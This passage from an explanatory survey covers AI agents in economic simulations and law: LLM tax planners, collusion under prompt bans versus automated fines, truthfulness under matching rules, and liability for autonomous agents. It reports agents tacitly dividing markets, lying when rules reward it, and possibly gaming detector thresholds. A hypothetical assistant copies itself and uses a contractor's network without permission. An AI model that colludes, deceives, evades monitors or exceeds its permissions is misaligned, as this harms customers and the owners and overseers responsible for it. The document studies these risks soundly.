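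A simulation can let workers respond to each new tax schedule. Salesforce's AI Economist did this with learning programs, and *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* reports that the AI Economist's policies produced social welfare about 16% higher than Saez's formula did. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the learning programs with language models.

The simulation has 100 workers, all run by the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. Each worker has a skill level, which acts as an hourly wage and is drawn from a distribution fitted to American census data for 2023. Each also has a short biography. One is an entrepreneur who sees high taxes as a punishment for success, and another is a teacher who considers them a civic duty. Workers choose how many hours to work, from 0 to 100 a week. A planner, also a language model, adjusts the rates in the seven federal tax brackets by up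 to 20 percentage points at a time, and the software shares the revenue equally among the workers.

The planner cannot evaluate a tax schedule until workers have adapted to it. It reached 62% of the best possible welfare when a tax year lasted 8 steps and 90% when it lasted 128, with no further gain from longer years.

Welfare is the sum of all workers' utilities, each divided by the worker's pre-tax income so that low earners count for more. It was 93% higher under the planner's tax schedule than under the 2024 federal rates, and 114% higher under a schedule that Karten and colleagues found by a grid search, their version of Saez's method. Saez's method also produced higher welfare than the planner in a simpler test with three brackets. The researchers claim in their abstract to improve on Saez, but the planner did worse in both tests. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the planner, however,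 because they started both Saez searches from the planner's own solution.

The 93% gain is less impressive than it looks, because much of it could come from finding tax rates that the simulated workers approve of. Workers' utility rises with income and falls with hours, but in the seven-bracket version they also lose a fixed amount if they are dissatisfied with the tax system. Llama decides in character whether they are dissatisfied, and its opinion of what an entrepreneur would accept is weak evidence about real entrepreneurs. The researchers set the penalty so that a mismatch of one bracket would halve a worker's utility, and removing such a penalty doubles utility, which is a gain of 100%.

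Karten and colleagues also let workers vote at the end of each tax year on whether to replace the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose and fell with the quality of the winner's policy. The small society illustrates a risk of governing agents by majority vote, although two out of three voters can exploit the third under any such system.

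### A ban with and without fines

A competition authority has to get firms to obey a rule that costs them money. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a market with no rule against collusion, one with a ban written into the agents' prompts, and one with automatic detection and penalties.

The market comes from Lin and colleagues' *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024). It has two firms and two products. Each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the cheaper product is different for each firm. If the firms make Q units of a product in total, each unit sells for 100 − Q/2 dollars. In the paper, agents divided the products between them without exchanging a message. In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up with the whole market for one product, and neither returned to a market it had left.

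Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues score collusion from 0 to 4 by comparing two measures with their values under competition, where neither firm could earn more by changing only its own output. The first is the concentration of each product's market, measured as the sum of the firms' squared market shares. The second is how unevenly each firm divides its output between the products. The table shows the scores for three possible outcomes of a round.

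| | Competition | Each firm takes one product | Each firm makes 30 units of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of each product | 73.3 | 60 | 60 |
| Price | $63.33 | $70 | $70 |
| Profit per firm | $1,444 | $1,800 | $1,500 |
| Customers' gain per product | $1,344 | $900 | $900 |
| Collusion score | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Dividing the market reduces customers' gain by a third, but it reduces the gain to society as a whole by only about 3%, because each firm makes the product it can make cheaply. Under the equal quotas in the last column, customers pay the same high price and firms also waste money on production, yet the quotas score 0. A firm could therefore obey a rule against specialising and still overcharge.

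The ban in the prompt covered coordination, market division and restricting output, and warned the agents that their decisions might be monitored. In the version with penalties, a program without a language model checked for suspicious patterns. It could issue a warning, then fine a firm 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and finally suspend it from the market. Firms could recover their standing by diversifying. A public file listed every penalty and the conditions for it, and a permanent log recorded each decision, so anyone could trace a fine to the rule that triggered it.

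In three of the six pairs of firms, both firms used the same model (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash). In the other three, each firm used a different one of these models. Each pair ran 15 times under each rule, for a total of 90 runs per rule.

| | No rule | Ban in the prompt | Detection and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with a score of 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
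| Runs with a score of 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Penalties lowered the average score by 1.28 standard deviations compared with no rule and by 1.21 compared with the ban alone. The score fell for all six pairs (p = 0.031). The ban alone lowered the score for four pairs and raised it for two. For example, Grok-4 Fast's score fell from 3.20 to 2.40, while GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

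This suggests that adding a rule to the prompt may not stop the cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, but the two cases differ. An agent that emails a competitor to propose a price can easily recognise that it is breaking a ban on price agreements, whereas a firm that gradually drops its less profitable product may not connect this with the word "collusion", especially when the same prompt tells it to maximise profit.

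The penalties worked mainly through use. The software issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. A simple condition from the paper shows when punishment should deter a firm that cares only about profit:

p·S ≥ Δπ

Here p is the chance of punishment, S is the expected loss from it, and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion. In the example, dividing the market earns each firm an extra $356 per round. A 35% fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630, so it deters the firm if the chance of a fine is at least 56%. A 100% fine deters the firm if the chance is at least 20%.

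It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the fines. The firms also received a notice every round with their status and advice to diversify, whereas the ban never changed. A version with the notices but no fines would separate the two effects.

The result also makes the detector look better than it should, because the detector measures the same concentration and specialisation that determine the score. The researchers chose the size of the fines in pilot runs to reduce severe market division, though they then fixed the rules and collected new runs for the main comparison. They acknowledge that agents could learn to game such thresholds. No run scored 0, so the agents did not settle on equal quotas like those in the table. The detector might also have caught such quotas, because it separately flags firms whose quantities stay too similar. Total profit fell by 16%, which fits a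 real decline in collusion, but the fines account for part of the fall. Prices would be a better test, because they show what customers pay, however the firms divide the market.

### Rules that make honesty pay

Some rules need no fines because agents gain nothing by lying. Economists call a rule strategy-proof if telling the truth is at least as good as any lie, whatever the others do. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Yukihiro Hoshino and colleagues tested whether AI agents tell the truth under such rules. Five agents sought places with five others, playing students and schools, job seekers and companies, or parents and nurseries. All the agents knew one another's preferences, which made lying as easy as possible.

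Under the deferred acceptance rule, each student first applies to their favourite school. Each school provisionally keeps the applicant it prefers and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. A school can drop an earlier applicant for one it prefers, and places become final only when no applications remain. A student therefore risks nothing by naming a popular school first. Under the Boston mechanism, acceptances are final at once. A student rejected by a popular first choice may find their second choice already full, so students can sometimes do better by falsely ranking their second choice first.

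Hoshino and colleagues compared five such rules with two kinds of free negotiation. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model (GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash), rule, setting and preferences. A match is stable if no student and school would both rather have each other than their assigned partners. Deferred acceptance produced a stable result in at least 86% of trials in every combination. When the software paired agents at random to negotiate, the figure never exceeded 60%. Negotiation worked better when agents chose whom to approach, and with some preferences it did almost as well as the formal rules.

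The agents were also more honest than people. In the two sets of preferences that can be compared with an earlier human experiment, agents submitted their true ranking 95% of the time under deferred acceptance, compared with about 55% for people. An adjusted version of the rule gives students better places on average but is not strictly strategy-proof. Under this version, the truthful share rose to about 70% for people but fell to 87% for agents. A school authority that chose the adjusted version because it makes families more honest would have to reconsider if families let AI agents fill in the forms.

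Under the Boston mechanism, agents often lied and tended to get better places when they did. Under the adjusted rule, their lies often backfired, so the agents could exploit a simple loophole more reliably than a complicated one.

Strategy-proofness also did not perfectly predict truthfulness. A rule called top trading cycles, in which students in effect swap their priorities at different schools, is strategy-proof but harder to understand. Gemini's answers were truthful less often under it than under the adjusted rule, while GPT's were truthful more often. Agents were also less truthful as job seekers than as students or parents, although the underlying problem was identical, and the drop was most noticeable with GPT.

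The agents sometimes named the rule or its best strategy in their reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither. The theory was evidently in their training text. Hoshino and colleagues see this as an opportunity for designers, because publishing a clear explanation of a rule may help future agents follow it. For the same reason, the high rates of honesty may not carry over to a newly invented rule.

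### Rules that outlive the model

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the statistical models that governments used to compare policies. These models summarised how people had behaved in the past, but people change their behaviour when policy changes. Suppose unemployment has usually been low when inflation was high. A government that raises inflation to create jobs may not get them, because workers and firms will come to expect the higher inflation and build it into wages and prices.

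Simulating agents partly addresses this criticism, since the agents see the new rule and can respond to it. Karten and colleagues add that elections reduce the problem by letting the rules change along with the economy. Elections may help a society correct a bad policy, but a government can't use them to predict which policy will work. The Llama-based workers also learned how people react to taxes from text about existing tax systems, so their response to a very different system could be badly wrong.

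AI agents' behaviour can change even if policy doesn't. A company can move all its agents to a new model in a day, and a rule that researchers tuned on the old model may fail. Karten and colleagues' tests suggest this risk. When they replaced Llama with GPT-4o, the simulation reached 98% of the best possible welfare instead of 90%. The ban on collusion helped with Grok-4 Fast but seemed to backfire with GPT-5 Mini. All the models in that experiment already have successors.

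Researchers can test for this by tuning a rule on some models and then applying it, unchanged, to a model they had set aside. They could also give an agent the full text of the rule and reward the agent for evading it. If Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' detector passed both tests, researchers would have much better reason to expect it to work on next year's models.

### What a regulator could use

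Competition authorities were interested in pricing algorithms before language models could trade. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite papers on the subject from the OECD (2017) and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (2018). Authorities could use simulations to decide what to check for in real markets, such as whether a majority of agents exploits a minority, whether agents ignore a ban that nobody enforces, and whether firms avoid being flagged by a detector while still charging too much.

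A regulator could also use a ranking of candidate rules if the ranking holds across models. Detection with penalties worked better than a written ban for all six pairs of firms, so a regulator would have good reason to try it first. The choice between top trading cycles and the adjusted form of deferred acceptance is much less certain, because the two models ranked them differently.

The simulations give weaker evidence for exact numbers, such as the best tax rate or the right fine. The best tax rate depends on how strongly workers respond to taxes (their elasticity), and nothing in Karten and colleagues' results shows that the workers simulated with Llama respond as strongly as people do. The right fine depends on how often the authority catches offenders. The simulated detector has data on every firm's output in every round and can calculate what competition would look like, while a real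 authority often doesn't know firms' costs and may have to prove its case in court. If a real authority caught one offence in ten, it would take a fine of about $3,560 to deter the firm in the example, which is almost twice the firm's profit for the round and more than the harshest fine in the simulation.

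## Ownership, identity and liability for autonomous economic actors

In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' simulated market, the software deducted fines directly from a firm's profits. A real court has to find someone who can pay, and under current law that can't be the AI agent, because an agent owns nothing. Some lawyers and economists want to give agents a legal form of their own, while others would make the owner pay in full.

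### What the law allows now

A legal person is anyone or anything that can own property, make contracts and appear in court in its own name. Humans and companies are legal persons, but AI systems are not.

| Can an AI system… | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| own property? | No | No | No |
| make a contract? | Only for a person or company | Only for a person or company | Only for a person or company |
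| be a company's only director? | Not in a Delaware corporation; other forms are less clear | National law decides; not in a German GmbH | No |

Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two programs can form a contract that binds the people or companies using them, even if no human reviews it. Similarly, in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and made the airline compensate a passenger the chatbot had misinformed.

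Jurisdictions differ on whether a company needs a human director. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out in *How to Count AIs* that Delaware requires corporate directors to be human, while Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations that govern themselves through software. The UK's Companies Act requires at least one human director. In 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, raised legal personality for AI as an option but did not recommend it.

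In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making advanced robots "electronic persons". By 2020 the Parliament had decided that AI systems did not need legal personality. The Commission later proposed a directive on liability for AI, but abandoned it in 2025. Member states must apply a new Product Liability Directive from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. Someone whose agent overpaid for a holiday would have to rely on contract law or other national rules.

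In the United States, Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. However, a company is a legal person, and none of these laws expressly forbids a company from following an AI system's instructions. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by barring AI systems from owning property or serving as directors or managers.

An agent can also control money that it doesn't own. If it holds the only key to a digital wallet, a court may decide who owns the contents and still be unable to seize them.

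### A company without people

In 2014 the American law professor Shawn Bayern described how software might gain the powers of a legal person without a change in the law. A founder sets up a limited liability company (LLC), a business whose members can write most of its rules. The founder signs an operating agreement committing the company to follow the software's decisions, transfers the software and some money to the company, and resigns as its only member. Under a widely used model law, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule.

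The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that the model law doesn't support Bayern's reading. An operating agreement is an agreement among members, so it is doubtful that one can keep a company in existence once it has no members. A judge would probably also hesitate to let a default rule about missing members create a new kind of legal person. A founder who relied on Bayern's argument would be taking a considerable risk.

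Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, thought founders could reach the same result in other ways, for example with companies that own one another. He called for a ban on businesses run by algorithms. He expected them to be useful mainly for crime and worried that they would register wherever the rules were weakest. Appointing a human director who approves whatever the software proposes would be simpler than any of these arrangements, so a rule that requires a human director guarantees that someone is answerable, but not that a human makes the decisions.

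### When an agent hires an agent

Responsibility for a sub-agent depends on who runs it. If a shop's agent starts a copy of itself to check an invoice, the shop is responsible for the copy as it is for its other software. If the agent pays another company's agent to check the invoice, the shop has a contract with that company and can claim compensation for bad work. The shop's customers can still claim against the shop.

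In a longer chain, each company usually has a contract only with its neighbours. Suppose a shop pays an intermediary, the intermediary's agent hires a third company's agent, and that agent's mistake costs the shop $100,000. American and English courts rarely allow negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses, so the shop has to claim against the intermediary. If the intermediary has only $5,000, the shop depends on the intermediary's liquidator to pursue the third company. A thinly funded intermediary makes the shop's money harder to recover and also weakens the incentive to use a good model.

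The parties may also dispute whether the first agent had authority to hire anyone. A human agent binds the principal only within the authority the principal has given or appears to have given. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, doubt that these rules will work well for software with very broad instructions, such as to make a million dollars. Users may be unable to control what such an agent does, and few legal systems hold people liable for events they could neither foresee nor avoid. If Claudius's offer of a security guard job to a staff member had led to a lawsuit, the court would have asked whether the staff member could reasonably believe that Claudius was allowed to hire people.

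### Why an agent needs a lasting identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems of identity. "Thin" identity connects an AI system's actions to a human who may have to answer for them. "Thick" identity picks out the agent itself, a group of AI processes that pursue the same goals over time. In their opening example, a user asks a home assistant to speed up the internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' models, and the household ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist. Arbel and colleagues argue that punishing the user would do little to prevent similar cases, because the user couldn't realistically have supervised the agents' actions.

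They would therefore impose penalties on the agents too, and they use the example of twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why this requires thick identity. If Betty breaks the law and Anna always gets the blame, Betty has no reason to stop unless she cares about Anna. If the twins share a goal and don't mind who achieves it, one can accept the punishment while the other carries on. A court therefore has to punish both, and a software agent may have thousands of twins.

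The identity must also last. Suppose an agent earns $20 a day from honest work and values each day's income at 99% of the previous day's. Its future earnings are worth 20 × 0.99/0.01, or $1,980, today, so a $500 fraud isn't worthwhile if it ends the business. But if the agent can reopen under a new name the next morning for a $50 fee, the fraud leaves it $450 better off.

Arbel and colleagues (March 2026) propose the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. A public register would list its owners and an identification number. The owner gives a managing agent a master key, a secret code for signing the company's decisions. The manager can issue narrower permissions, such as one to buy goods for up to $100. A bank or supplier checks each signature against the register. Anything signed with a valid permission counts as the company's own act, so the company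 can't escape liability by blaming a sub-agent.

The company's property is meant to hold its group of agents together. Any agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, so a manager should give broad powers only to agents that want the same things it does. If the manager chooses badly, those agents waste the company's assets and the company goes bankrupt. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to behave like single agents with consistent goals, whose behavior fines can influence.

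Some simulated results support parts of this argument. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' simulation, firms divided the market less when they faced penalties, which is moderate evidence that agents respond to penalties. In Zhang and Shang's, agents behaved differently when running out of energy had real effects, though most of that change came from two pairs of worlds. Agents could not return under a new name in either study, so neither tests whether penalties need a lasting identity to work. Arbel and colleagues invite sceptics to try an online simulation of how language models respond to legal incentives, but they report no figures from it.

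The evidence on careful management is less favourable. The avoidable overdrafts in *E-Commerce Bench* and the uncorrected record in Krishnan's simulated company suggest that agents can manage a company badly without any conflict of goals. *Economy of Minds* offers some support for selection, though mostly from small tests. Selection favours whatever makes money, so it will favour lawful companies only if the authorities catch enough unlawful ones.

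The signatures would solve the more specific problem of forgery. The forged board papers that persuaded Seymour Cash to give everything away would have failed a signature check. Signatures wouldn't help against prompt injection, because the attacker gets an authorised agent to sign. Payments like the ones these attacks diverted in *Magentic Marketplace* would bind an A-corp, even though its owner never wanted them.

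### Companies with little to lose

Arbel and colleagues would give A-corps limited liability, so that owners normally lose only what they have put in. They hope that this will encourage people to register their agents, but it also weakens the penalties. Suppose a company with assets A can gain g from a risky action that has a probability p of causing damage far greater than everything it owns. If the damage occurs, the company loses A + g. The risk stops paying when:

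p(A + g) ≥ g, which means A ≥ g(1 − p)/p

A company with $1,000 in assets would accept a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of damage to gain $500, because it would have $1,350 on average afterwards. The expected damage to other people is $10,000, twenty times the gain. Requiring the company to hold at least $4,500 in assets would remove the incentive in this case, but victims could still recover at most $5,000 from a company with only that minimum plus the $500 gain. Compensating them fully would take insurance or a claim against the owner.

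Courts can make owners pay if they have misused a company, for example by mixing its money with their own or committing fraud. This is called piercing the corporate veil, and it is hard to predict when a court will do it. In Walkovszky v. Carlton, a well-known New York case from 1966, a taxi owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The court held that this alone did not make him personally liable to an injured pedestrian. Dividing a fleet of software agents in the same way would take minutes. Arbel and colleagues want courts to show little tolerance for such arrangements, and expect registration costs to discourage owners from setting up a company for every agent.

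An agent has reason to protect a company's money only if it expects to use that money for its own goals, but the owner can take the profits as dividends and close the company. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that an owner might let successful agents spend part of the assets as a kind of salary. No simulation has tested this arrangement. An owner might also reasonably refuse to fund goals that nobody chose, especially if an agent could behave well while saving up for something harmful. Arbel and colleagues reply that a registered company's assets are at least visible and open to seizure.

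### Registers, reputations and cheap transactions

Hadfield and Koh see registration as a foundation of any market that extends beyond people who know one another. Firms, for example, must register before they can sue or be sued, but agents have no equivalent. They describe two possible routes without choosing between them. A registered human could answer for everything an agent does, or the agent could become a legal person with assets that a court can seize.

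They also ask how long a register should remember misconduct. A permanent blacklist gives agents a reason to behave, but it could exclude an agent forever for an accident and steer business towards a few agents with long records. In one theoretical model they cite, cooperation always breaks down when long-lived participants can manipulate their records, but participants with moderately long lives can sometimes sustain it.

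Simulations provide little evidence about these choices. The broken promise in Zhang and Shang's worlds shows what can happen when agreements aren't binding, but not how long a record should last. In AI-Work, the designers decided in advance how much reputation would count. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which learning programs cooperated more when they could write formal contracts, which is better evidence for enforceable contracts than for any particular kind of register.

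*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) describes tools that such a register could use. Each agent would have a permanent digital identifier and signed certificates, such as a marketplace's confirmation of a completed sale. A regulator could revoke a certificate after misconduct. Some payments would also require proof that a unique human is behind the agent. Without that proof, if a community of 100 people gave 100 credits to each identity, one person with 49 additional fake identities would receive about a third of the credits. This is a good reason to have such a check, but no simulation described here has tested one.

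Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to make it cheaper to verify identities and enforce contracts, but they don't assume that everyone would gain from a "Coasean singularity". Applying for jobs has become so easy that many firms report several times as many applications as before. A firm that could identify each applicant's owner could limit applications or require a small deposit.

Customers in *Magentic Marketplace* did worse when their assistants received longer lists of businesses. This is moderate evidence that easy search alone does not make a market nearly frictionless, at least with models from 2025. The prediction that companies' boundaries will shift rests almost entirely on economic theory. The closest test, Krishnan's comparison of a hub with a market, covered only 15 small tasks.

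### Markets with controlled borders

Tomašev and colleagues use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of markets where agents trade with one another. They classify these economies by origin and by permeability. An economy is intentional if someone designed it, or emergent if it grew out of many separate decisions. It is permeable if money and shocks can pass between it and the human economy, and impermeable if they can't.

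| | Mostly impermeable | Permeable |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | The simulated town in Pokhara | Anthropic's Project Deal |
| Emergent | Websites that exclude agents by demanding a phone number | Agents that buy data and services over x402 |

"Virtual Agent Economies" expects an agent economy to arise unplanned and open to the human economy unless governments and companies act together, because no single firm can close the border. Its main cautionary example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in American share prices. The paper suggests giving agents their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, so that a crisis among agents would spread less easily. Designers would have to supply this currency, since Krishnan and Imas's agents never turned their IOUs into money. None of the simulations tests whether a separate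 currency would contain a crisis. A completely closed economy would be useless to the agents' owners, so the protection would be weakest where agents did the most valuable business.

To share out scarce resources such as computing power, Tomašev and colleagues adapt an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user receives the same amount of agent currency, and the agents bid on their users' behalf. The result is fair if no user would prefer another's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Dworkin called this the envy test. Tomašev and colleagues concede that a better agent may still bid more effectively.

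Project Deal suggests that this is a serious weakness. Its participants had equal budgets, yet those with the stronger model got better prices, and hardly anyone seemed to notice. A market could therefore pass the envy test because the losers didn't know they had done worse. The participants were haggling over second-hand goods, so this is only indirect evidence about auctions. MarketBench is closer, since two models that were equally good at the work won very different shares of its auctions.

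Tomašev and colleagues propose three levels of oversight. AI overseers watch transactions and flag suspicious ones, a second automated system can freeze accounts while it gathers evidence, and human experts decide the hardest cases. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment gives moderate support to automatic monitoring, but their detector followed fixed rules and didn't use a language model. In Project Vend, an AI agent supervising another approved most requests for leniency. Tomašev and colleagues also recommend holding a coordinated group of agents liable as one entity, like a company. They support this only with legal argument and don't settle who would pay if the group had no money. They recommend small supervised trials first, for instance on a university's energy grid.

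### Leaving owners fully liable

The law professor Jack Balkin argues that when machines cause harm, the law should decide how to divide rights and duties among the humans involved. On this view, an agent remains a tool however independently it acts, and an identifiable owner pays for all the damage. If the owner in the earlier example could pay, they would not take the risk, because they would face an expected bill of $10,000 for a gain of $500.

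Arbel and colleagues object that liability can't deter an owner who had no practical way to prevent the harm. They compare an AI agent to a violent employee, whom the law punishes in addition to any negligent employer. But an owner who can't prevent an agent's mistakes can still decide whether to use the agent, how much money to give it and which purchases a human must approve. Andon Labs, for example, required a person to approve every order, which prevented MacBooks from going out for $5. The comparison is also imperfect because an employee has their own money to lose. A fine on an A-corp comes out of the owner's investment, so financially it is a capped fine on the owner.

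Full liability also has drawbacks. An assistant that hired the wrong sub-agent could bankrupt a household, and some owners would be too poor to pay or live out of reach of the courts. Compulsory insurance, as for cars, would help with the first two problems, and insurers would have a reason to charge more for unreliable agents. Developers would also have to be liable in some cases. Hadfield and Koh point out that a developer could sell agents to competing shops, and those agents could keep prices high without any agreement between the shops. The developer would then be better placed than any shop owner to prevent the harm.

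The simulations with penalties aren't evidence for A-corps over full liability, because the software could have charged the same fines to an owner, who could then have changed the agent's instructions or replaced its model. Researchers could compare the two directly by running three kinds of market. In the first, agents would pay damages from a limited balance and could start again under a new name. The second would be the same, except that names would be permanent. In the third, an owner would pay all damages and could replace the agent. If permanent names reduced misconduct as much as full liability did, the case for A-corps would be much stronger.
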